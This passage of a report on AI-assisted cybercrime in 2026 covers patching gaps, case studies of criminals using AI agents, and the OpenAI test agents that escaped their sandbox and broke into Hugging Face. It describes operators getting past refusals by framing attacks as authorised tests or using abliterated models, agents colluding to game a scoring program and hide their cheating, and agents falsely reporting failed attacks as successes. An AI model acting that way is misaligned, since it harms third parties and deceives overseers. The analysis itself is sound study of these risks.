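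The plan is probably weakest at installation. Suppose the gap is 135 days, about as long as the one between Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro, and a patch is ready after 60. That leaves 75 days to install it. A firm that installs updates every month will be protected in time, but a dental practice whose technician visits every six months has only a 41% chance of a visit in those 75 days. Attackers don't need to know which practices are late, because an agent can try them all.

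Small organisations get some fixes without doing anything. A firm that keeps its email and accounts on a large provider's servers benefits as soon as the provider installs a patch, and many phones and laptops update themselves. Problems are more likely in a neglected old file server, or in specialised software whose maker has gone out of business and will never patch it.

In April, AISI recommended measures that don't depend on finding particular flaws: regular updates, strict access controls, secure settings and thorough logs. It also pointed organisations to Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme covering the basics. The range results give this advice some support. K3.1 Pro succeeded three times on the network with baseline protections, once on the network where machines were also patched and accounts had fewer privileges, and never on the most secure one. The numbers are small,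 and on the second network the agent also had to get in from outside. But if stronger basic protections do cut an attacker's success rate to a third, they triple the cost of each success, which matters to someone who attacks for profit.

Moonshot argues that defenders can use the weights too, for instance to check old code that rarely gets a security review. This does little to help a dental practice that has nobody to run the model or act on what it finds.

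Moonshot also offers a rule for when to publish. According to Maier, the company does not want open weights to extend the limits of hacking ability, and it describes K3.1 Pro as weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. The rule keeps open-weight models behind closed ones, but three months is shorter than any gap AISI has measured. It also compares them with closed models, whose hosts try to block hacking. Comparisons with other open-weight models conflict. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash did slightly better on Moonshot's own test, which suggests that releasing K3.1 Pro added little, but K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach its level on AISI's ranges, which suggests that the release added a good deal.

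The next period of warning has already begun, because GPT-6 Astra, which can solve Zero Energy, was available when Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, people will be able to download a comparable model by late May 2027 at the latest. Martin quotes a similar forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. By then, installing every available patch may not be enough to stop attacks, because Zero Energy had no known weakness to patch.

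## AI agents found in criminal operations in 2026

Since July 2026, security companies have published detailed accounts of criminals and state-linked groups using AI agents against real organisations. Unlike tests on a cyber range, these cases can show how many targets an operator has to try, how much work a person still does and whether the attack makes money.

Nearly all the accounts come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, which benefit when the threat looks new and serious. Police have confirmed part of one case, and a victim has confirmed a leak in another. Most of the other claims each rely on a single company's interpretation of logs or files.

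Press reports also tend to confuse open-source agent programs with open-weight models. An agent program such as OpenCode supplies the loop and the tools but not the model, which can run on the user's own machine or be hosted elsewhere. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026), a breach may have exposed the AI access keys of 1.4% of OpenCode's users, so some people clearly run it on hosted models. A gang's use of OpenCode is therefore not evidence that it used open weights.

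### JadePuffer

The security company Sysdig believes it recorded the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an agent that entered an internet-facing server through a known flaw, searched it for passwords and then attacked a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

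The evidence that a model was running the attack is fairly good. The agent sent more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining each step. After a failed login, it took 31 seconds to produce a fix that involved several changes. Sysdig knows much less about the operator, whose instructions it never saw. It also could not tell where the agent got the database's administrator password. A person may have chosen the victim and supplied the password.

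Clark does not name the model, which could have been open-weight or hosted. The agent searched for keys to hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Someone with a stolen key can run a hosted model at the key owner's expense, and Clark puts the cost of such an attack close to zero. Renting a private server costs much more, but the hosted model's host could notice the requests and cancel the key.

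The agent botched the extortion by displaying the encryption key once and never saving or sending it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The payment address in the ransom note also matches a well-known example from Bitcoin's developer documentation. The model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. But the address is a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, and Clark cannot rule out that the operator controls it.

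Clark mentions a "jail" and "planted" text, which suggests that the first server was a decoy Sysdig had set up to attract attackers. The operator was active again within weeks. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a second campaign, this time with software built to destroy AI model files.

### The 3AM attack on schools

3AM is a ransomware group that works through affiliates, outside criminals who carry out the attacks. On 3 November, the security company Bitdefender published Baciu's investigation, *3AM Hits European Schools*, which describes how one affiliate broke into a group of schools in the UK and used that access to reach others.

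Much of the evidence that the attacker used a model comes from the timing of the commands. When a command failed, the next attempt followed 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. Moving to a new task took minutes. Baciu infers that a person chose the tasks while a model handled the retries. One command also used a login method that did not match the software's manual, a typical mistake for a model working from memory.

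This is plausible, but nine retries are not many. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's computer, so it cannot say which model the attacker used, where the model ran, or whether a person was copying text back and forth, and the case is therefore not evidence either way about open weights.

### Twelve agents and eleven countries

The clearest case of an open-weight model being used to attack real organisations comes from Taiwan. *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on 4 November, describes a system of twelve agents that one operator aimed at hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The targets included banks, universities, emergency services and military systems.

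BOSSAI agents took data from or gained access to about ten of their hundreds of targets, in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). That is roughly 1% to 5% of the targets, if "hundreds" means between 200 and 900. In Thailand, the operator selected 489 possible targets at 45 institutions, and the agents took data from three universities.

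The most serious confirmed loss was a set of emergency dispatch records from seven districts of Taipei, including times and street-level locations. The agents also attacked five other targets connected with Taiwan's emergency services and got into one, a supplier whose database still had its default password. At another, a scanning tool reported a critical flaw that did not exist.

Commercial models helped the operator build the system but refused to attack anyone, and several asked him to prove that the work was legal. Chinese open-weight models also refused and cited computer crime law. He then settled for abliterated models, which he ran himself. Acronis found that these were less effective and limited by a lack of computing power.

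The models created a good deal of work for their operator. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* reports that some agents recorded failed attacks as successful. The agents could not communicate with one another, so the operator pasted one agent's output into the next by hand. He had told them not to bother him. They skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as out of scope.

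Acronis could reconstruct all this because the operator had left his own server open, with more than 90,000 files on it. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau has since confirmed that attackers used the system against ambulance dispatch services. In mid-November, the bureau searched eight addresses and named three suspects. The courts ordered two of them detained. The bureau alleges that the suspects sold the records to funeral companies, which could then contact families shortly after a death.

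No court has convicted anyone, and the police have not established that the three took part in all the attacks Acronis describes. But the police are outside the security industry, and they are the only source in any of these cases to identify a buyer. If the allegation is true, the income depended on finding funeral companies willing to pay for stolen records. This resembles the cashing-out problem Hughes and colleagues described.

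### Ransomware affiliates with OpenCode

At the end of November the security company CloudSEK described another open server, which belonged to an affiliate of the ransomware group Rhysida. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) summarises the findings. The agent scouted targets, worked on tools and kept notes so that a new session could continue where the last had stopped. A person set the targets and approved sensitive steps. A standing rule barred the agent from testing stolen passwords without permission.

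Most of this operator's many attempts failed. A scan of hundreds of thousands of British internet addresses for one flaw produced no confirmed success. The operator never found a real target for an attack written for another flaw, and bulk password guessing opened no accounts.

The successful break-ins exploited ordinary weaknesses. Some remote-access systems accepted previously leaked passwords and did not require a second proof of identity. A forestry company had left a default password unchanged. The most damaging weakness was an unpatched flaw in Metabase, an analytics program, that let the operator read every database connected to it. The notes list connection details for more than a hundred databases. ThreatRoundup's *A Rhysida Affiliate Left Its Whole Playbook on an Open Server* concludes that a small business could have closed these routes with two-step login and regular updates.

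A court in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais has confirmed a leak of files, and CloudSEK considers this operator the most likely source. The operator tried an employee's password on the court's remote-access system in October, but a request for a second proof of identity stopped the attempt.

The affiliate's earnings are unknown. Rhysida itself asks for large sums. CybelAngel's *Rhysida Ransomware Explained* reports that the group demanded 30 bitcoin, about €2 million, in August over data it said it had taken from Berlin's state network. No evidence links this affiliate to that demand, and many victims never pay.

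IntelFusions names OpenCode but not the model used with it. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a similar case from October, in which affiliates of two other groups, INC and The Gentlemen, connected OpenCode to commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. A person wrote instructions for each victim and reviewed every step. When a model refused, the operator usually reworded the request as an authorised security test rather than looking for a more compliant model.

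SOCRadar, the company that investigated, estimates that the affiliates targeted 62 organisations. As with Rhysida, passwords mattered most. At one victim, a single reused password opened the remote-access system, the servers, the backups and the security software.

The word "commercial" does not rule out open-weight models on a third-party host, but either way somebody could have noticed the requests.

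### State-linked groups

Governments do not need to profit from using agents, so the counterargument about competition does not apply to them. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports a finding by TeamT5, a Taiwanese research company, that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malware.

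TeamT5 could not always identify which model the hackers used, but says DeepSeek's models are popular with Chinese hackers because they perform well and are easy to customise. Customising suggests that the hackers download the weights, though DeepSeek also offers hosted versions. AI may not have caused the doubling in attacks, since a government can also order more attacks or hire more people. TeamT5's count also includes failed attacks.

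Coverage of a second state-linked case mixed up agent programs and models. In August the Israeli company Dream described an attack that compromised 85 government accounts in Taiwan and took more than 2,500 personnel records within four days. The attackers then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* attributes the attack to "eight open-source AI models", but the only tools it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent programs.

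The number eight may come from the same confusion. A security specialist quoted in the article says Dream documented up to eight subagents working at once, and eight subagents can all run on one model. The attackers also presented the job as a routine security exercise to get around the models' refusals. They would have had little need to do this with abliterated models, so they were probably using models with at least some safeguards intact.

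Dream did not attribute the attack to a particular group. It found notes in simplified Chinese, which mainland China uses, but this is only suggestive and far from proof of a government operation.

### The cases compared

| Case | Model | Who did what | Targets | Money | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JadePuffer | unknown | agent ran the attack; person's part unclear | one database server destroyed | no payment confirmed | Sysdig recorded it, probably with a decoy |
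| 3AM affiliate | unknown | person probably chose tasks; model probably handled retries | a group of UK schools, then others | unknown | Bitdefender investigated the break-in |
| BOSSAI | open-weight, refusals removed | agents scanned and attacked; person passed results between them | hundreds tried, about 10 reached | records allegedly sold to funeral companies | operator's open server |
| Rhysida affiliate | unknown | agent scouted and built tools; person set targets and approved steps | hundreds of thousands of addresses scanned; number reached unknown | unknown | operator's open server |
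| INC and Gentlemen affiliates | commercial, through a host | agent carried out steps; person approved each one | about 62 tried; number reached unknown | unknown | operators' open servers |
| Taiwanese government | unknown | agents chose and changed their methods; person's part unclear | 85 accounts compromised | apparently not the aim | archive of files found online |
| Chinese state-affiliated groups | often unknown; DeepSeek popular | AI did routine tasks and helped write software | attacks more than doubled | not the aim | TeamT5's research |

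BOSSAI is the only case in which an open-weight model definitely carried out the attack. Many of the other entries are "unknown" because the output a model leaves on a victim's machine doesn't show which model produced it.

The money column is also nearly empty, partly because victims rarely announce that they have paid. As a result, no case can show whether agents make crime more profitable. An operator with an agent might earn more than before, or might just fail against more targets.

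### What held the operators back

The first obstacle was breaking in. Agents could try many more ways into a system, but the ones that worked were mostly those any competent intruder could have used. Even in the Taiwanese government case, the agents' search for unknown flaws produced no confirmed way into the live systems. IntelFusions reasonably concludes from the Rhysida files that the agent made it easier to keep trying everything at once.

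As in the ransomware example earlier, attempts that cost little can be profitable even when nearly all of them fail, and leaked passwords are common enough that attackers can find some just by continuing to try. Organisations that use weak passwords and install updates late were already the easiest victims, and attackers are less likely to overlook them when repeated attempts cost little.

The operator's own time was a less obvious limit. SOCRadar found 8,257 messages in 133 sessions. If half of them came from the agent and the operator spent a minute on each, then

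$$\frac{8{,}257}{2} \times 1\ \text{minute} \approx 69\ \text{hours}$$

If the log covers all 62 organisations, that is a little over an hour per organisation. At that pace, 1,000 organisations would take about 28 weeks of full-time work, so a person who approves every step cannot run thousands of agents, however cheap the computing is.

The BOSSAI operator let his agents work alone to save time, but then had to sort out their false reports. JadePuffer's agent also worked alone, and it apparently discarded the one thing the victim might have paid for. Operators in 2026 therefore had to choose between close supervision, which limited how many targets they could attack, and loose supervision, which let mistakes ruin much of the result. More reliable models will ease this trade-off.

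AI agents already help attackers work faster. In *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026), Heath Renfrow of the recovery company Fenix24 says that an agent may do in minutes what took an experienced attacker several hours. Defenders then have less time to notice an intruder before the damage is done. Renfrow still recommends the usual updates, access controls and monitoring, because the damage looks the same whether or not the attacker used AI.

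Refusals also hindered operators, to varying degrees. They led the BOSSAI operator to switch to weaker models, while the INC and Gentlemen affiliates got past some refusals by rewording their requests. Acronis says it is unclear how the commercial models would have responded if the BOSSAI operator had forged a letter of authorisation, but the other affiliates' experience suggests that it might have worked.

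This protection may already be weaker than it was during the BOSSAI attacks, which began in April according to the police. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, refused none of AISI's simulated attacks. Because those attacks were simulated, the model might still refuse a blunt request to rob a named bank. But an operator facing the same choice today could download a far more capable model, if he could afford to run it.

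### Hosted and open-weight misuse

These cases provide little evidence that serious misuse happens mainly with open-weight models. The INC and Gentlemen affiliates used AI through a hosting service. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) describes another gang that used the agent in Cursor, a commercial programming tool, once it had passwords or another way into its targets' systems.

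The INC and Gentlemen affiliates got hosted models to help by calling the attack a test, which strengthens the case for including hosted models in the baseline for marginal risk. Open weights added to the risk in the BOSSAI case because, after the hosted models had refused, the operator could carry on with models that nobody could switch off.

Companies that host AI models can also detect misuse when the criminal makes no mistake. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code agent to attack about thirty organisations. It said that a few of the attacks had succeeded and that it had banned the accounts.

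Reports like this one also distort any count of cases. Hosted misuse may look more common than open-weight misuse only because more people are in a position to see it. Nobody knows how much open-weight misuse goes unseen, so the two can't be compared fairly.

### Whether this is mass misuse

*Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens, Reuters, January 2026) describes an attempt by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys to study open-weight models in use. Over 293 days, the companies examined thousands of internet-accessible servers running models through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. They found hundreds of cases in which somebody had explicitly removed the safeguards.

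The researchers could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity.

That figure could overstate or understate criminal use. An instruction that "could" enable harm is not a crime, and a security researcher's model might well have one. But the figure would miss operators who type each harmful request separately instead of putting it in the standing instructions, and careful criminals, who would not leave their servers open to inspection. Outsiders can also take over such servers and use them for spam or phishing, even when the owner's instructions are harmless.

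According to Digital IT News' *Securin 2025 Ransomware Report*, the security company Securin found that AI was critical to carrying out only a small number of the ransomware campaigns it observed in 2025. Criminals used AI mainly to save effort, and people made the operational decisions. In the 2026 cases, agents went further, carrying out long stretches of an attack.

LeMagIT's *Ransomware : un affidé Rhysida s'est également mis à l'IA* (2026) reports that a growing number of ransomware groups have affiliates who use AI in their attacks. A separate IntelFusions briefing reported record ransomware activity in the third quarter, with small gangs claiming most of the victims. That pattern would appear if new gangs could start up easily, but also if a large gang broke up into several small ones. The record total also does not measure how many of the attackers used agents.

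The documented cases don't amount to mass misuse. Most involve established ransomware gangs or state-linked groups that were probably attacking organisations before they had agents. The cases don't show what many feared, which was large numbers of ordinary people telling an agent to make money. The BOSSAI operator comes closest, since he apparently worked alone and Acronis presumes he wanted money, but he built a system of twelve agents and seems to have worked hard at it.

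The operations described above were also all break-ins, so they leave out scams. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI for 2024, and investment scams accounted for more of that than any other category. An agent that writes to pensioners or runs a fake investment scheme could do much more financial damage than one that breaks into company networks.

### What detection would miss

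Most of these operations were discovered because the attackers were careless. BOSSAI, the Rhysida affiliate, and the INC and Gentlemen affiliates all left servers open. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports seven exposed servers in the last case. *Researchers Discover Cybercrime Server Containing AI Tools, Phishing Kits and Stolen Data* (Kathir, 2026) describes another exposed server. Attackers who cannot secure their own servers may also be worse than average at running agents, in which case the success rates in these files are lower than the average attacker's.

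Investigators who find an open server can recover the agent's conversations, records of its failures and sometimes its model. Those who don't, as in Bitdefender's case, have only the traces left on the victim's side, which look much like those of any other attack. In an earlier Bitdefender analysis of about 700,000 security incidents, 84% of the serious attacks used tools already present on the victim's machines. An agent using the same tools would be hard to tell from a person, especially if the operator told it to leave out the helpful comments that gave JadePuffer away.

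Investigators can misidentify an operator even with access to an open server. Two companies examined overlapping parts of the Rhysida affiliate's infrastructure within a few days of each other. Hunt.io concluded that a Chinese-speaking crew was using Russian software, while CloudSEK concluded that the operator was a Russian speaker.

Small frauds are the least likely crimes to appear in these reports, because the companies that publish them protect organisations' networks. No security team investigates when a retired teacher loses $400 to a convincing email. The victim may tell the bank or the police, who will probably record it as an ordinary scam. The published cases could look the same even if thousands of people were already running agents on their own machines to commit small frauds.

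## The Hugging Face break-in and the problem of tracing an agent to its operator

Even a victim with a skilled security team may not find out who was running an agent. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform where many people download open-weight models. When Hugging Face published an account of the attack, neither it nor OpenAI knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

The models behind the break-in were closed, and nobody intended a crime. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could hack. It ran the test without the filters it uses on its public models, in an environment that should have had no open access to the internet. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a program that fetched software packages for them. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its servers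 between 11 and 13 July. The internal research model did most of the damage.

The evaluators METR and Redwood Research later studied the agents' logs. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the scoring program worked so they could trick it.

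### How the two companies found the link

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it could not identify the model that had carried it out or tell whether that model was hosted or open-weight. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to examine what its agents had been doing. It found access keys for Hugging Face among files the agents had saved in a stranger's storage account, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of the keys because its attacker had taken them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own role from this reply. OpenAI publicly admitted its role the following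 day.

Hugging Face might have traced the break-in to OpenAI without help, since the network name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the name or whether anyone at Hugging Face had recognised it. A criminal might not leave such a clue. Greenblatt found that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, although they did try to hide their cheating from the scoring program.

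The rest of the trail led to people who had nothing to do with the attack. The agents worked through a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. They used a public dataset on Hugging Face itself to send commands to the servers they had taken over. Hugging Face could reconstruct about 17,600 of their actions because it recovered logs from the Modal program while stopping the intrusion, according to its timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

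### An operator who stays silent

*The Agents are Escaping*, a newsletter essay written soon after the admission, considers what would have happened if someone had run the agents anonymously on an open-weight model. OpenAI took ten days to come forward, but Hugging Face then had an identifiable company to deal with. An anonymous operator would have no reason to come forward, and the victim would have nobody to sue. The essay predicts that such victims would hold the model's developer responsible instead, which could make companies less willing to publish their best models.

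The worry about anonymity seems right, even apart from the operator's silence. When an attacker uses a hosted model, investigators who identify it can ask the host for the attacker's account details and instructions. With an open-weight model, they learn only that the attacker is one of the many people who downloaded it.

Agents that run on hosted models can't always be traced to their operators either. If someone uses a stolen access key, like those JadePuffer's agent was looking for, the records show the key owner's name. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace than those using OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, because the Chinese companies don't report criminal use of their products. They could start reporting the criminal use they detect on their hosted services, but no developer can report on copies that run elsewhere.

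In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI predicted that open-source models would soon have comparable abilities and that people might use them for deliberate attacks. OpenAI sells a rival product, so it has some commercial interest in giving that warning. But Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download ten weeks later, and the British tests suggest that the model could at least attack a weakly defended network.

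### What a lower chance of being traced is worth

Tracing matters because it is part of the expected penalty. Suppose an agent can commit a fraud that brings its operator $4,000 after costs. Being punished would cost the operator $100,000 in fines, legal fees and lost earnings, and courts punish half of the operators whom investigators trace. Then

$$\text{expected penalty} = \text{chance of being traced} \times 0.5 \times \$100{,}000$$

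If the operator has a 10% chance of being traced, the expected penalty is $5,000 and the fraud loses $1,000 on average. At 4%, the expected penalty falls to $2,000 and the fraud makes $2,000 on average.

Lawmakers could restore the old expected penalty by raising the punishment to $250,000. That would do little to deter someone who doesn't have $250,000 or who feels sure of getting away with it. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

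Victims also lose more. In the free-entry model, if computing costs $500 a month per agent, cutting the expected penalty from $500 to $200 raises the total stolen from $2.5 million to about $3.6 million a month.

Few operators will do this calculation, and many will misjudge the odds of being traced. Someone who wrongly believes that a private agent makes them untraceable will act as if the expected penalty were zero. Publicised arrests could therefore deter people even if the true chance of being traced stayed the same.

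### Records that can still lead to the operator

An operator with a private copy of a model still needs a computer to run it on, a way to reach victims and a way to get paid. Each usually leaves a record with a company that the police can approach.

A company that rents out servers knows which account used a given machine at a given time, and how the customer paid. If the model runs at home, the internet provider may be able to match the connection to an address. These records are useful only if they identify the right person. An operator may have opened the account with someone else's identity, or may be using a machine without its owner's knowledge. In the Hugging Face case, Modal's records would have led first to the customer whose program the agents had taken over. A server company may also be in a country that answers foreign police slowly or not at all, and it may have deleted its logs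 by the time police can get them.

Anyone who runs a fake bank website or a server that controls an attack often needs a domain name, the address people type to reach a site. The company that registered the domain has contact and payment details for the buyer. These may be false, but a court can still order the domain's seizure. Lee describes how the US Justice Department seized domains on 26 August that were used by a scanning platform and a traffic relay built by a Chinese contractor group. The platform's scanners all reported to fixed domains, so investigators had something to seize, but by then the group had been active since May 2018.

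Agents could make such seizures less useful. Hugging Face says its attackers' command system moved by itself between public services, so seizing any one domain would not have stopped it. Setting up and moving these channels is tedious for a person, but an agent can do it continuously.

Following the money is probably the best way to find an operator, because one who wants an income eventually has to receive it. Banks must identify their customers and can halt a suspicious payment or freeze an account. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, add that banks can often reverse a payment too. These controls fail when the account is in another person's name or the money has been moved elsewhere before the victim notices.

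Cryptocurrency weakens the controls but leaves a more durable record. Anyone can see the amount of each payment and the addresses involved, but the addresses have no names attached. Nobody can freeze a bitcoin account or reverse a bitcoin transaction. Marino and Juels write that this is true of blockchains in general, but the companies behind some dollar-linked coins can freeze them. The main chance to identify an operator is when they exchange coins for ordinary money, because regulated exchanges have to check their customers. Some exchanges check badly or operate where checks aren't required, and mixing services obscure where coins came from. But the public record doesn't expire, so one careless withdrawal can expose an operator even after years of caution.

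Many frauds also need recruited helpers, such as people who receive stolen money in their own bank accounts and pass it on for a cut. The police can find these people through their accounts and question them, but a helper may know only a username. If an agent did the recruiting, the helper may never have dealt with a person.

Helpers are a bigger risk to large operations than to small ones. If each helper has an independent 2% chance of leading the police to the operator, an operator with fifty helpers has about a 64% chance of being found, compared with 2% for an operator with one. Among fifty operators with one helper each, only one would be found on average. The risk of being traced through helpers therefore deters mass misuse by many separate people less than it deters the same amount of fraud by one gang.

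These records are useful only if somebody asks for them, and the police are unlikely to do that for a single small fraud, especially if the cloud company is in one country and the exchange in another. Banks and police can partly make up for this by linking complaints, because a hundred reports about the same receiving account justify more work than one.

### Identification for agents

Some researchers have proposed giving agents their own identification. An operator would prove who they are to an issuer, perhaps a bank or a software company. The issuer would give the agent a digital credential that is hard to forge, and the agent would present it to the websites it uses. A website wouldn't need to learn the operator's name, but the police could ask the issuer for it if the agent did harm.

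Credentials for agents could work well where a business can turn unidentified agents away. A marketplace might let only agents with credentials list goods, which would give honest operators a reason to get them. The marketplace could also more easily ban an operator who keeps returning with new agents.

A fraudster with a downloaded model can leave the credential out and have the agent pose as a person using an ordinary browser. To prevent this, websites would have to make users prove they are human, which would take away some of everyone's privacy. An agent can also use a real person's identity. In a public dataset, OpenAI's agents found working keys to 14 Hugging Face accounts. Credentials also don't help a pensioner who gets an email from a fake bank, because the pensioner has no credential to check.

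Identification probably wouldn't have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI never meant its agents to reach outside websites during the test, so it would have had little reason to give them credentials for doing so.

Marino and Juels suggest other measures, including shut-off switches for agents that handle cryptocurrency and better tools for spotting such agents from their transactions. The transaction tools are more promising for this purpose because they don't need the operator's cooperation, whereas an operator who controls the software can remove a switch.

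### When the operator is known

A court can do much more about an AI agent when it can find the operator, as a lawsuit against OpenAI shows. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes a suit that the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed on 29 September. The suit asks a Californian court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, and seeks no damages. OpenAI calls it "completely without merit".

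California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, asking a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers dangerous (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that he asked for complete records of the agents' activity and $100 million worth of computing power for people building defences. Both the lawsuit and Delangue's requests depend on knowing whose agents they were.

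OpenAI was both developer and operator here, but the case is also relevant to people who run somebody else's model. The September complaint cites AB 316, a California law that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm on its own. If a rule like this applied to individuals, someone who told an agent to "make as much money as you can" and then checked only the balance could not use that defense. The victim would still have to find that person and prove the rest of the case.

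A stricter rule could make operators pay for any harm their agents do, even if they didn't know about it. The argument for this is that operators would have a reason to watch their agents, whereas a rule based on knowledge rewards them for not looking. The argument against it is that even a careful operator can miss a great deal. OpenAI had a security team and monitoring software, and on 27 June its staff linked suspicious network activity to agents under test but decided that the test didn't need to stop. A shop owner with one agent would be far less likely to notice such a problem, and might give up a useful agent rather than risk paying for its mistakes.

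Criminal law usually depends more on intent. Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the main American anti-hacking law, and compared the break-in to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped and spread across the internet in 1988. A commenter replied that prosecutors had proved intent in the Morris case, but that OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Delangue saw "no malicious intent".

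Proving intent should be easier against someone who told an agent to rob people, because the instruction is evidence. A company hosting the model may have a copy of the instruction, but if the operator downloaded the model, the only copy may be on the operator's own machine, which the police have to find before the operator wipes it.

Some operators would stay out of reach even if investigators identified them. A victim who wins a judgment against someone with no money gets nothing. Governments may refuse to hand over a suspect, especially one who works for them. The Chinese contractor group whose domains the Justice Department seized worked for a company whose clients included China's security ministry and army. American officials could name the company, but they can't expect China to send the company's staff to an American court.

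### Open-weight models on the defenders' side

Hugging Face's investigators needed an open-weight model themselves. They first asked leading hosted models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, but the hosts' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one.

The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model privately also let the investigators analyze the log without sending the stolen keys in it outside the company.

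Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in this account. However, OpenAI (2026), which has no such interest, confirms that the investigators were already using open models when its staff got in touch. The episode is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can hinder a victim in an emergency. Hugging Face says this is no argument against having safeguards, and it advises security teams to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens.

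The case is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models. GLM-5.2 was far behind the best closed models at attacking a network in the British tests the same month, but it could still interpret an attack by much stronger models. Interpreting a log seems to take less skill than breaking in, though that may change if attackers use agents that are better at hiding their activity.

Hugging Face's analysis with GLM-5.2 also did not establish who was responsible. When the company published its statement after the analysis, it still didn't know which model had carried out the attack.

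Hosts could solve much of the problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. OpenAI gave Hugging Face this kind of access after the attack. An approved team would still have to send its logs, including any stolen keys, to an outside company, which some victims will not want to do. Many victims could not run a large model privately instead. In the comments on Hugging Face's statement, one person asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for organisations with few processors. Another replied that GLM-5.2 could run on four small machines without costing a fortune.

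## The 2026 open letter and the White House exemption for open models

On 16 July 2026, the day Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the model had revived efforts within the US government to ban advanced Chinese models. The White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries debated sanctions and trade bans, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

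A ban would have hurt the many American companies that use Chinese models for their low prices. It would also have benefited companies that sell closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this a possible case of regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep competitors out.

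### What the letter claims

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter dated 24 July. Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign, and Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft later put the number above 270. Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter never mentions China or Moonshot, though it appeared a week after the release of Kimi K3.

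The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, protect privacy and keep users independent of any one supplier. They say open weights also let startups, universities and public bodies build on a model without training their own, and make developers, hosts and chip makers compete for customers. Few people dispute these benefits.

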